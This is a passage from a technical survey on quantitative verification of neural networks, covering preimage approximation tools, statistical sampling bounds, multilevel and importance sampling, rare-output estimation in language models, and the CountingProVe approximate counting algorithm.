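For *input splitting*, PREMAP tries a cut along every input and keeps the one with the best smooth score. The smooth score helps early on, when the polytopes are often empty and a plain count of points would be zero for every cut. For *ReLU splitting*, PREMAP picks the unit that divides the sample points most evenly. The chosen ReLU then needs no relaxation in either part. PREMAP also uses the sign of that ReLU's input in each part to improve the rest of the bound. For example, where the input z is negative, adding βz to a lower bound on the output keeps it valid for any β ≥ 0, and a well-chosen β can cancel slack from earlier layers.

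In the example network, the first polytope covers 33.3% of the square, all of it provably safe. The true safe rate is 78.9%, so the coverage is 42%. The better of the two possible input cuts, at x₁ = 0.5, raises coverage to 63%. Splitting on h₁, as in the previous section, raises it to 91%, which meets a 90% target with two polytopes. Together they cover every input with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.25. Splitting on h₂ would raise coverage only to 48%, but PREMAP's rule of choosing the most even split ranks h₁ and h₂ equally because each divides the square exactly in half.

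ReLU splitting works well here because the network has only two ReLUs, and one split removes half of the relaxation. In larger networks with few inputs, one input cut can settle many ReLUs at once. On a pole-balancing task with four inputs, *PREMAP* needed 3 polytopes with input splitting and 106 with ReLU splitting to reach 75% coverage. On a lunar landing task with eight inputs, input splitting needed fewer polytopes (36 compared with 134) but took longer (35 seconds compared with 14), because trying every cut is slow. With hundreds of inputs, trying every cut can exhaust a graphics processor's memory, so ReLU splitting is the practical choice.

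### Proving that a share of inputs is safe

An under-approximation of the safe set contains only safe inputs, so if it fills at least a share p of the region, at least that share is safe. The two polytopes above fill 71.9% of the square, which proves that at least p = 70% of it is safe.

An over-approximation of the safe set cannot prove such a claim, because it may include unsafe inputs. Linear relaxation over the whole square gives y ≤ 1.75 − 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂, and the inputs where this bound is at least 0 fill 95.8% of the square. Only 78.9% of the inputs are actually safe, so using the over-approximation to conclude that 90% are safe would be wrong. An over-approximation can only disprove a claim, which it does when it covers a smaller share of the inputs than p.

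However, an over-approximation of the *unsafe* set gives a proven lower bound on the safe share, because every input outside it is safe. *PREMAP* used this to obtain under-approximations from INVPROP for its comparisons.

If the under-approximation is still too small, PREMAP keeps refining it. With ReLU splitting, it eventually fixes every ReLU. The polytopes are then exact, so a volume below p disproves the claim, and the method is complete as well as sound. For input splitting, *PREMAP* proves only soundness.

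Both proofs assume that the volumes are exact, but PREMAP estimates volumes by sampling. Apart from rounding errors, every input in a returned polytope is certain to have the claimed label. The coverage is an estimate because nobody knows the size of the true set. The volume of the polytopes is also an estimate unless a separate program computes it exactly, which is feasible for networks with a few inputs but #P-hard in general. Sampling error matters when a result is close to the threshold. In two of its three tests with p = 90%, *PREMAP* reports a proved share of 90.0%, which would leave almost no margin for such error.

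α,β-CROWN could not determine within its time limit whether a digit classifier was correct for all changes of up to 0.04 in each pixel's brightness. In three seconds, PREMAP returned two polytopes of correctly classified images that covered 100% of this region "up to sampling error". True coverage of 100% would prove the classifier correct for all these changes, but a sampled estimate does not. If 10,000 random points all fall inside the polytopes, up to about 0.03% of the region could still lie outside them, at 95% confidence.

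If the volumes are only estimates, running the network on random inputs estimates the safe rate equally well with far less work. For a network with many inputs, the advantage of the polytopes is that they show *where* the network is certain to be right.

### PREMAP's results

On the car-parking network, *PREMAP* reached 94.5% coverage with four polytopes in about one second, while the exact method took 53 minutes. On the aircraft networks with 21 hidden units, it took 11 seconds on average and needed 15 polytopes to reach 91% coverage.

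Larger control networks, which later work used to compare PREMAP with sampling methods, took longer. With a target of 75%, the largest region for the pole-balancing network (two layers of 64 ReLUs) needed 31 seconds and 66 polytopes. The lunar lander, with the same hidden layers but eight inputs, needed 76 seconds and 97 polytopes. An aircraft formation task with eight inputs and two layers of 256 ReLUs needed almost ten minutes and 677 polytopes. Over-approximations generally needed less computation, because the box around each region limits how far they can extend beyond the true set.

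The image tests used a digit classifier with 784 inputs and six layers of 100 ReLUs. The target set contained all altered versions of an image that the network still classified correctly. Some alterations changed every pixel slightly, while others changed a small rectangular patch arbitrarily.

| Alteration | Polytopes | Estimated coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels, up to 0.06 | 2 | 100% | 3 s |
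| All pixels, up to 0.07 | 40 | 76% | 29 s |
| All pixels, up to 0.09 | 563 | 75% | 366 s |
| 3 × 3 patch, centre | 1 | 100% | 3 s |
| 4 × 4 patch, centre | 678 | 43% | 514 s |
| 7 × 7 patch, corner | 7 | 86% | 6 s |
| 8 × 7 patch, corner | 954 | 21% | 677 s |

The difficulty can rise suddenly. PREMAP solved the corner patch problem in six seconds, but with seven more pixels in the patch, it had made little progress after eleven minutes. The number of altered pixels does not reliably predict difficulty, because altering all 784 pixels slightly was easier than altering 16 central pixels freely. Larger changes leave more ReLUs undecided, and each undecided ReLU loosens the bounds.

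The extra term βz made a large difference to some of these results. Without βz, PREMAP reached only 17% coverage for changes of up to 0.09, even with 733 polytopes.

### Faster splitting and convolutional networks

Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, improved ReLU splitting in their tool PREMAP2. Their most effective change was to how the tool chooses which ReLU to split. They compared ten scoring rules and found that choosing the most even split, as PREMAP does, tended to slow progress. PREMAP2 instead combines four rules that measure how much slack each ReLU's relaxation adds.

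It also saves time by skipping the slow optimisation for regions where it appears unnecessary, such as those where no sample point belongs to the target set. A third change carries the effect of each split back to earlier layers, but this helped only slightly because the extra computation cancelled much of the gain.

With ReLU splitting and a ten-minute limit, the original PREMAP reached 49% coverage on a lunar landing task, while PREMAP2 reached its 75% target in 30 seconds. On the formation task, coverage rose from 0% with PREMAP to 47% with PREMAP2. Björklund and colleagues acknowledge that input splitting suits some of the tasks better, so these comparisons exaggerate the practical gain.

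The image results are more important because they include convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across a whole image and so have many ReLUs. The first layer of the network that Björklund and colleagues tested has 28,800. The task was to find at least 90% of the ways to fill a small patch on a traffic sign photograph without changing the network's answer. The patches ranged from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels, so between 27 and 108 inputs varied. The table shows the share of cases that each tool completed within ten minutes. PV, the tool by Boetius and colleagues from the previous section, splits only on inputs.

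| Tool | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| PV | 29% | 13% |
| PREMAP | 50% | 36% |
| PREMAP2 | 85% | 70% |

PREMAP draws its sample points once and divides them at every split, so small regions end up with very few. PREMAP2 draws new points when a region runs short. It also calculates confidence intervals for its volume estimates by *bootstrapping*, which means resampling its points many times and recording how much the estimate varies. With 2,000 points per region, most intervals were less than one percentage point wide. To check the intervals, Björklund and colleagues tested whether PREMAP2's ordinary estimates fell inside them. This is a weak test, because the estimates and the intervals come from the same method, and the true volumes remain unknown. Bootstrapping also shows no uncertainty when every sample point lies inside the polytopes, because every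 resample then gives 100%.

A fairness test shows how large the sampling error can be. PREMAP2 estimated how often a network with two hidden units predicts a high income for men, using weighted samples to represent an uneven input distribution. It split both ReLUs, so its polytopes were exact. Yet its estimates averaged 69.5%, with a spread of 1.5 percentage points between runs, while PV's guaranteed bounds were 67.8% and 68.8%. The error was largely due to the uneven weights, which made the sample only about 7% as informative as an evenly weighted sample of the same size. On a larger network with 15 hidden units, PREMAP2 finished in about half a minute, while PV's bounds for men were still 7.5 points apart after ten minutes.

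Even with faster splitting, the running time is unpredictable. In 2026, Marzari and colleagues defined the approximate form of AllDNN-Verification as returning disjoint polytopes that lie wholly inside the target set and cover at least a chosen share c of it. They point out that there is no theoretical bound on how much refinement PREMAP or PREMAP2 needs to reach a given c. The tools have to keep refining and estimating their coverage until they reach c or run out of time.

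## What random sampling can guarantee

PREMAP and PREMAP2 estimate their coverage by running the network on random inputs. The same procedure can estimate the violation rate directly. It works for any architecture and tests the network as it actually runs, including rounding errors. However, any bound it gives can be wrong with some small probability δ, because the random sample may be unrepresentative.

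### Estimating the violation rate

Suppose we draw n inputs independently from the region. Each is unsafe with probability p, the violation rate, so the draws behave like tosses of a biased coin. Let p̂ be the share of draws that are unsafe. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often p̂ misses p by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To derive it, let X be 1 for an unsafe draw and 0 for a safe one, and let S be the sum of X − p over all n draws. For any t > 0, p̂ exceeds p by at least ε exactly when e^(tS) is at least e^(tnε). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the mean of e^(tS) divided by e^(tnε). Since the draws are independent, that mean is a product of n equal factors, and each factor is at most e^(t²/8) because X stays within an interval of length 1. The resulting bound, e^(nt²/8 − tnε), is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). Underestimates obey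 the same bound, which explains the factor of 2. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the number of draws:

n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

For an error of at most one percentage point at 99% confidence, this gives 26,492 draws (rounded to 26,500 in the section on intractability). Halving ε quadruples this number, but reducing δ from 1% to one in a million increases it less than threefold. The number of inputs and the size of the network affect only how long each run takes.

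Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a violation rate of 50%, so its interval is wider than necessary when violations are rare. An exact binomial interval is tighter. If k draws are unsafe, the upper end of the interval is the rate at which k or fewer violations would occur with probability δ/2, and the lower end is the rate at which k or more would. The altered example network, with the constant 0.9, has a violation rate of 0.375%, so a sample of 26,492 inputs contains about 99 violations. From that count, Hoeffding's inequality gives a range of 0% to 1.37%, while the exact interval is about 0.28% to 0.48%.

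The exact method also gives a much smaller margin of error on a real network. Marzari and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network on a million random inputs for φ2 in 0.6 seconds and found that 0.75% were unsafe. At 99% confidence, the margin of error is 0.16 percentage points by Hoeffding's inequality and about 0.02 points by the exact method.

### When every sample is safe

Suppose all n draws are safe, and we want to conclude that more than a share R of the region is safe. If the safe rate were R or less, the probability of n safe draws in a row would be at most Rⁿ. Requiring Rⁿ ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives

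n ≥ ln δ / ln R

With R = 99.5% and δ = 0.1%, this is 6.908/0.0050125, or 1,379 draws. For other targets, the table gives the number of draws needed, all of which must be safe.

| Safe share to show | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 688 | 1,375 |
| 99.5% | 598 | 1,379 | 2,757 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 6,905 | 13,809 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 69,075 | 138,149 |

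The number of draws required grows in proportion to 1/(1 − R), but in Hoeffding's formula it grows with the square of 1/ε. A one-sided Hoeffding bound with a margin of 0.5 percentage points needs about 138,000 draws at 99.9% confidence, a hundred times as many.

This test takes little compute, but many good networks fail it. A network with a violation rate of 0.1%, well within the 0.5% limit, gets through 1,379 draws without a violation only about a quarter of the time. If a tester draws a new sample after a failure and reports only the clean one, the stated confidence is false. A tester who wants to allow for one violation must decide this beforehand and draw 1,843 inputs instead.

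The formula also assumes that the draws are independent, come from the distribution the claim is about, and were not used to train or adjust the network.

### Wilks's tolerance limits

Marzari and colleagues derive the same number from a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. A *tolerance limit* is a number computed from a sample such that, with a chosen confidence, at least a chosen share of all future values lie on one side of it. Wilks showed that the smallest of n sampled values can serve as such a limit, so with probability 1 − Rⁿ, at least a share R of all outputs are no smaller than the smallest sampled output.

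To prove this, let U be the share of all possible outputs that are at least as large as a given sampled output. If the outputs have a continuous distribution, U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The share of outputs above the sample minimum is the largest of the n values of U. It is at most R exactly when all n values are at most R, which happens with probability Rⁿ.

If the smallest sampled output of the example network is 0 or more, every output above it is safe too, so Wilks's result implies the zero-failure bound. The direct argument is simpler and doesn't need a continuous distribution, which matters for ReLU networks, whose output can be constant on part of the region. Wilks's result also gives a margin. If the smallest of 1,379 sampled outputs is 0.3, then with 99.9% confidence, at least 99.5% of the region has an output of 0.3 or more.

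Marzari and colleagues estimate the network's output range as the interval from the smallest to the largest sampled output. This interval always lies inside the true range, while bound propagation gives intervals that contain the true range. Claiming that at least 99.5% of outputs lie within the sampled interval would take 1,843 draws, the same number as the test that allows one violation. But their tool uses only the lower end to call a box safe and only the upper end to call it unsafe, so the smaller number of draws is enough for each decision.

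### What the confidence refers to

In the enumeration paper, Marzari and colleagues state that if the sampled outputs are all safe, then with probability α (which is 1 − δ) at least a share R of the region is safe. This probability refers to the draw of the samples, before anyone sees the results. It isn't a probability about the particular network, because a fixed network either has a safe rate of at least R or doesn't.

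The difference matters when many networks go through the same test. Suppose a company tests 100,000 networks, each with a violation rate of exactly 0.5%, and certifies a network as having a lower rate if all 1,379 random draws are safe. About 100 networks pass, and all of their certificates are false, even though the test meets its guarantee of passing at most one in a thousand such networks.

A probability about the network itself requires an assumption about how common bad networks are. If every violation rate from 0% to 100% is assumed equally likely before sampling, then after n safe draws the probability that the safe rate exceeds R is 1 − Rⁿ⁺¹, which is almost the same number. A different assumption could give a very different probability, as it does for the company's networks.

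### The part that may still be unsafe

No number of safe draws can show that the violation rate is zero. At R = 1 the logarithm in the denominator is 0, so the required sample is infinite. The bound also doesn't limit where any remaining unsafe inputs lie or how easy they are to find.

If the constant in the example network is 0.99, the violation rate is 0.00375%. A sample of 1,379 inputs then contains no violation about 95% of the time, and it is correct to conclude that at least 99.5% of the square is safe. But all the unsafe inputs are next to the corner (1, 1), so testing that corner reveals a violation.

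When a network has many inputs, a set can fill a tiny share of the region and still be close to almost every point in it. Suppose a network takes 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1 and fails whenever the average brightness exceeds 0.531. If each pixel is drawn uniformly at random from that range, the average is rarely far from 0.5, so only about 0.13% of images are unsafe. Yet brightening every pixel by just over 0.03 makes a typical image unsafe.

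Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that when there is an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. Unsafe inputs may have zero probability under the input distribution, in which case sampling will never find them.

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) offers a partial defence of sampling. For each image, it compares the largest change for which its tool certified that at most about 0.1% of the altered images were misclassified with the smallest change that two standard attacks needed to fool the network. The average correlation was about 0.85 for both attacks, so sampling gives a fair idea of which images are easier to attack, but the correlation does not give a lower limit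 on the change an attacker needs.

Sampling avoids this weakness when it only guides a search for proofs, as in the regression-tree tool by Li and colleagues.

### Testing against a threshold

Often a user only needs to know whether the violation rate is below some limit θ. A network with a rate of 30% should fail a 10% limit after very few draws, without a precise estimate. PROVERO, the tool by Baluta and colleagues, takes advantage of this. The user chooses the limit θ, a margin η and a failure probability δ. The tool is meant to answer "yes" if the rate is at most θ and "no" if it is above θ + η, in each case with probability at least 1 − δ. Either answer is acceptable for rates in between.

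PROVERO first checks whether the rate is far below θ or far above θ + η, which takes few draws. It tests values closer to the limit only if the result is still unclear. Each check can be wrong, so the tool divides δ by the largest number of checks it might make. In the paper's example, with θ = 10%, η = 0.1% and δ = 1%, PROVERO needs 4,246 draws when the true rate is 30%. The paper's baseline, which estimates the rate directly, needs 55 million.

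Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on 38 image classifiers, the largest with about 50 million hidden units. It reached a yes-or-no answer on more than 95% of the problems, within 10 minutes each for the smaller networks and about 33 minutes for the larger ones. ERAN, a leading verifier at the time, timed out on all of the large networks, but its task was to prove that there were no violations at all, which is much harder. PROVERO also handled a network that adds random noise to its own calculations, because sampling only needs the runs to be independent.

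The paper reports that PROVERO used between 27 and 687 times fewer draws than the baseline, but the baseline uses a loose formula. A plan based on Hoeffding's inequality would need only a sixth as many draws as the baseline for the same decision. In the setting with the largest saving, θ = 0.01% and η = 0.1%, PROVERO averaged 80,424 draws. A fixed plan based on exact binomial probabilities needs only 10,600 draws in that setting. It answers "yes" if at most four of the inputs drawn are unsafe, and both error probabilities are below 1%. A plan that can stop early helps most when the true rate is far above the limit, but may need extra draws when the rate is close to zero.

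PROVERO's guarantee also has a small gap. The proof uses a bound on overestimates that is valid only if the overestimate is no larger than the rate itself, and the paper omits this condition. The experiments include the setting θ = η = 0.1% with δ = 1%. By the paper's formulas, the first check then draws about 16 inputs and answers "no" if any are unsafe. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the probability of this wrong answer is about 1.6%, above the guaranteed maximum of 1%. Using exact binomial probabilities would fix the problem.

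### Why rare failures are expensive

If a system fails once in a million queries and receives a million queries a day, it fails once a day on average. To distinguish it from a system that fails ten times as often, we need to estimate the failure rate with a small *relative* error. No fast method can guarantee this for every network (see the section on intractability).

With plain sampling, the typical error of p̂, as a fraction of p, is √((1 − p)/(np)), or about 1/√(np) when p is small. Since np is the expected number of violations in the sample, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 violations, and therefore about 100/p draws. Estimating a rate of one in a billion to that accuracy would take about 100 billion draws.

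A tester who doesn't know the violation rate p can keep drawing inputs until 100 violations have appeared. The sample size then adapts to p, but the process never ends if p is zero.

### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues reduced this cost with *adaptive multilevel splitting*, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. The method needs a score that shows how close an input is to breaking the rule, and the network's output y can serve as one. It works as follows:

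1. Draw N random inputs and find the 10% with the lowest y. The highest y among them becomes the first level.
2. Discard the other 90% and replace them with copies of the inputs that remain.
3. Move every input by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would raise y above the current level. This spreads the copies over the part of the region below that level.
4. Repeat from the lowest 10% of the new set until the level reaches 0, then multiply the shares together.

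For the example network with the constant 0.99, successive levels are near y = 0.506, 0.153, 0.042 and 0.006. Each level keeps a tenth of the inputs that met the previous one, and 37.5% of the last set are unsafe. Multiplying these fractions gives 0.1⁴ × 0.375 = 0.00375%, which is the true rate of unsafe inputs. With N = 10,000 and perfect mixing at each level, the relative error would be about 6%.

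For splitting, Webb and colleagues usually made 1,000 random steps per input at each level, which here would require 40 million runs of the network. Plain sampling reaches the same accuracy with about 7 million. Splitting needs fewer runs when violations are much rarer. At a violation rate of 10⁻¹⁰, it would need about 90 million runs at these settings, compared with about a trillion for plain sampling.

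Their main test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, with 500 properties that formal verifiers had already proved or disproved. Splitting found a violation for all 172 properties that had one, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws took three minutes and missed eight of the rarest violations. The two methods agreed closely where plain sampling found enough violations for a reliable estimate. They also agreed on an image classifier with about two million parameters, in cases where violations were common enough to check.

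Splitting gives the right answer on average if the inputs at each level are perfect random samples from the part of the region below it and the score has a continuous distribution. A finite number of random steps only approximates perfect sampling, and the score's distribution is not continuous if a ReLU network has a constant output on part of the region. The 2014 paper *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* lists choosing the levels and estimating each share efficiently as the method's two main practical difficulties. Splitting also has no counterpart to Hoeffding's inequality that gives a guaranteed error from N and the number of steps, a criticism that Baluta and colleagues make in the PROVERO paper.

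The method can fail seriously when a small unsafe patch lies in the middle of a very safe area. The inputs around the patch have high values of y, so the method discards them early and never approaches it. Repeated runs would then give similar estimates that are all too low. Webb and colleagues report that their runs agree, which shows that the random error is small but cannot rule out this bias.

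Any unsafe input that splitting returns is a counterexample. A result of zero only means that the running estimate fell below a cutoff. In one experiment the cutoff was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which is far too small to check by plain sampling.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution, in which unsafe inputs are common, and corrects for the change. If the original density is f and the new one is g, each unsafe draw x counts as f(x)/g(x) instead of 1. The expected value of the average over all draws is then the probability of an unsafe input under f, as long as g is positive at every unsafe input where f is positive.

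In the network with the constant 0.99, every unsafe input lies in the box with x₁ above 0.99 and x₂ above 0.995. This box covers 0.005% of the square, and 75% of it is unsafe. If we draw only from the box, we weight each violation by 0.00005, and 1,000 draws give a typical relative error of 1.8%. Plain sampling would need 80 million draws to match that error.

The method depends on knowing where the violations are. Suppose another unsafe patch, outside the box, covers 0.001% of the square. Drawing only from the box misses it every time. To satisfy the condition on g, we could take 10% of the draws from the whole square. Then 999 out of 1,000 runs still miss the patch and report about 0.00375%, although the true rate is now 0.00475%. The remaining run hits the patch and reports about 1%, because that one draw has a weight of 10. The average over many runs is correct, but a single run is almost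 certain to report too low a rate, and its results don't show that it missed the patch.

Error bars calculated from the observed weights are therefore not finite-sample guarantees. Hoeffding's inequality still gives such a guarantee if the weights have a known maximum, but in this example it would need 100 times as many draws as plain sampling for the same absolute error.

### Rare outputs of language models

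Boxes and polytopes have no natural counterpart for language models, because a language model's input is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) from a fixed vocabulary, with no range of values between one token and another. Sampling still works, since it only requires drawing inputs and running the model.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up a benchmark for estimating how often a given token would be a model's top prediction. They used three small models with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, such as random Python tokens ending in a colon. The tokens in each input were drawn independently. They chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, as measured with about 4.3 billion random draws, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would usually return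 an estimate of zero.

Two of their methods use importance sampling, and both use the gradient of the model's output to find input tokens that make the target more likely. One chooses each token independently, while the other changes one token at a time and so can find combinations of tokens that make the target more likely together. The first did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones.

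Their other approach, *activation extrapolation*, works without finding any input that produces the target. The most successful version records the model's last internal activations on n random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make n² artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the target.

This treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which can be wrong. Suppose the pair (a, b) is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). Then a and b are uncorrelated but never both 1. Recombining them at random gives (1, 1) one time in 16.

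In these tests, importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, which was more accurate than a constant guess. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching for inputs can be hopeless. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the hash as random would still give a good estimate of that output's probability.

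Wu and Hilton's comparison made methods that often returned zero look better than they were. The error measure is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that these probabilities are unknown in practice. They introduce an error measure that is defined for estimates of zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate.

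Parulekar and Liu also applied multilevel splitting to the model's internal activations, where small steps make sense. On the same benchmark, their method was generally more accurate than the recombination method when the measure penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When it penalized underestimates much more, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. Individual results were still unreliable, with the spread of the errors between target tokens ranging from a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000.

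Parulekar and Liu's method samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, so the result depends on the assumed shape of the distribution's tails. It may also count activations that no text can produce. Parulekar and Liu describe their results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. Even the reference values are uncertain. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion draws, so its estimated probability has a relative error of about 48%.

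Most language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a harmless answer many times and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five models each of 313 harmful questions 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. With random sampling, it gave a harmful answer to 74% of the questions at least once in 10,000 tries.

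Angell and colleagues estimated these probabilities with fewer answers by shifting the model's internal activations to make it more willing to answer harmful questions. They sampled from this altered model and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. They also mixed in some of the original model's word probabilities so that every answer the original model could give remained possible. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

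The comparison is weakest for the rarest answers. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, the reference sample of 10,000 contains only one harmful answer on average, so it cannot confirm an estimate precisely. The results also depend on another model to classify answers as harmful or harmless. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, these errors alone would produce an estimate of about 10⁻⁴.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method for predicting unwanted behaviour when a model receives far more queries than its developers could test. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour, fits a curve to the highest of these probabilities, and extends it to the larger number of queries. The forecast requires the test queries to resemble those the model receives in use and the curve to keep its shape beyond the data. Its proposed improvements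 are testing the fit and adding uncertainty estimates.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate rare probabilities without drawing any samples. Their method computes the means and covariances of the activations, and sometimes higher-order terms, layer by layer. For networks with random weights, n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, they prove that this can reach the same average error as sampling with about n times less computation, when the required error is small enough. In their experiments, the advantage grew as the event became rarer.

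This is compatible with the limit that Feischl and colleagues proved for integration. The error is still inversely proportional to the square root of the computing time, and the guarantee holds on average over random networks, whereas the limit concerns the worst case. Training changes the weights in ways that the proof of this guarantee does not cover, so the method gives no error bound for a particular trained network. Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound for random sampling, whatever the weights are.

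## Approximate counting by repeated random halving

Marzari and colleagues introduced the CountingProVe algorithm in the paper that named #DNN-Verification. The algorithm repeatedly cuts the region in two and keeps a random side, counts the unsafe inputs exactly in the small box that remains, and scales the result up to the whole region. Its lower and upper bounds on the violation rate each have a small, known probability of being wrong, so Boetius and colleagues call such methods "probably sound". The guarantee is correct, but plain sampling gives an equally strong one with far less computation, and the exact count helps little when violations are rare.

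### The idea from logic

Suppose a logical formula has M solutions, and the variable x₁ is true in two thirds of them. One way to find M is to estimate this fraction from a sample of solutions, set x₁ to true, count the 2M/3 solutions that remain, and multiply by 3/2. This works only if the sample is close to uniform, and sampling solutions uniformly is itself a hard problem.

Gomes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2007), in *From Sampling to Model Counting*, showed how to get valid bounds from samples of any quality. Their algorithm, SampleCount, sets x₁ to true or false by tossing a fair coin, and always multiplies the remaining count by 2. If x₁ has the same value in two thirds of the M solutions, the result is either 4M/3 or 2M/3, which averages to M. The algorithm uses the samples only to choose which variable to set next, picking the one that is true in closest to half of them, because even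 splits keep the results close to M. Once it has set enough variables, an exact counter can count the remaining solutions.

For a circuit-design formula with nearly 9,000 variables, SampleCount took 32 minutes to show, with 99% confidence, that there are at least 5.9 × 10¹³³⁹ solutions. Two exact counters found no solutions in 12 hours. Such bounds can be informative even when far too low. For one puzzle with 5.4 × 10³³ solutions, the lower bound was 1.2 × 10³⁰, about 4,500 times too small. Violation rates need much more precision, since an error of a factor of two could make a 40% rate look like 20%.

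### One run, step by step

CountingProVe applies the same idea to boxes of inputs:

1. Draw random points from the current box until m of them are unsafe.
2. Find the median of the unsafe points along one input, and cut the box there. The inputs take turns.
3. Toss a fair coin to decide which side to keep, and discard the other.
4. After s cuts, use an exact counter to find the violation rate in the remaining box, called the leaf.
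5. Multiply this rate by the fraction of the original region that the leaf occupies, and then by 2^(s−β).

The factor 2^s makes up for the unsafe inputs lost in the s cuts. The user chooses a small positive number β, and the factor 2^(−β) lowers the estimate slightly to make an overestimate less likely. The algorithm performs t independent runs and reports the smallest estimate as its lower bound.

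In the example network, the median x₁ value of the unsafe inputs is 23/32. The table compares a single cut at this value with a single cut at the midpoint of the square.

| Cut at | Side kept | Width of side | Violation rate in side | Estimate before the factor 2^(−β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23/32 | Left | 0.719 | 14.7% | 21.1% |
| 23/32 | Right | 0.281 | 37.5% | 21.1% |
| 1/2 | Left | 0.5 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
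| 1/2 | Right | 0.5 | 35.9% | 35.9% |

Both sides of the median cut give the true rate of 27/128. The midpoint cut gives an underestimate on one side and an overestimate on the other, but their average is still 27/128.

### Why the lower bound holds

Consider all the leaves in which a run could end. Reaching a leaf after s cuts requires s coin tosses to come out a certain way, which has probability 2^(−s). The estimate from that leaf is 2^(s−β) times the share of the whole region that is unsafe and inside the leaf. Multiplying the probability by the estimate leaves 2^(−β) times that share. The leaves cover the region without overlapping, so adding up these products gives the expected estimate:

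E[estimate] = 2^(−β) · p

where p is the true violation rate. This holds wherever the cuts fall.

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its mean with probability at most 1/k. A run overestimates p only if its result exceeds 2^β times the mean, which happens with probability at most 2^(−β). The smallest of t estimates is too high only if all t are, which has probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the values Marzari and colleagues use, the bound is 2^(−7), or 0.78%.

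The proofs published by Gomes et al. and Marzari et al. differ slightly from the one above. They fix the number of cuts s and then assume that each solution or unsafe input survives with probability 2^(−s). This can be false if s depends on which sides the run keeps, as it may when the algorithm stops cutting as soon as the exact counter can finish in time. The argument above avoids this problem, so the theorem is still true.

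Poor cuts loosen the bound but cannot invalidate the guarantee. If every run made only the midpoint cut, each would have a 50% chance of overestimating the rate. The chance that all 350 do so is 2^(−350), so the lower bound would almost certainly be 6.2%, which is valid but far below 21.1%. Small imbalances also add up over many cuts. If each of 17 cuts put 51% of the unsafe inputs on one side and 49% on the other, the smallest of 350 estimates would typically be about 20% too low, even before applying the factor 2^(−β).

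More runs increase the confidence, but they also tend to lower the minimum. Gomes and colleagues suggest averaging the runs in groups and taking the smallest average. The guarantee stays the same because Markov's inequality also applies to averages. In the midpoint example, 350 groups of 100 runs would raise the lower bound from 6.2% to about 16.5%, but would take 100 times as much computation.

The proof also requires the count in the leaf to be exact, or at least no higher than the true count. CountingProVe normally uses ProVe, the predecessor of ProVe_SLR, and ProVe stops splitting at a chosen precision. To check whether this affects the result, Marzari and colleagues repeated some runs with other verifiers and the same random seed. The intervals were identical to two decimal places.

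Marzari and colleagues also show that CountingProVe runs in polynomial time if every cut removes at least a fixed fraction of the problem. A median cut may remove less. In the network with the constant 0.99, the median x₁ of the unsafe inputs is about 0.996, so keeping the left side removes only 0.4% of the square. A polynomial running time would not contradict the hardness results, because the theorem does not guarantee that the lower bound is close to the true rate.

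### The upper bound

To get an upper bound on the violation rate, CountingProVe counts safe inputs instead of unsafe ones and subtracts the resulting lower bound on the safe rate from one. If every cut in the example network were perfectly even, the lower and upper bounds on the violation rate with β = 0.02 would be 20.8% and 22.2%.

Each bound fails with probability at most 0.78%, so by the union bound both hold with probability at least 98.4%. Marzari and colleagues report the confidence of a single bound as if it applied to the pair, and describe their intervals as having at least 99% confidence. Raising t from 350 to 383 would guarantee at least 99% confidence for both bounds together.

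The choice of β also limits how narrow the interval can be. On average, the lower bound on the unsafe rate p is at most 2^(−β)p, and the lower bound on the safe rate is at most 2^(−β)(1 − p). The average gap between the lower and upper bounds on p is therefore at least 1 − 2^(−β), whatever p is. For β = 0.02, this minimum is about 1.4 percentage points.

### Results on small networks

Marzari and colleagues compared CountingProVe with their exact splitting counter on seven small networks.

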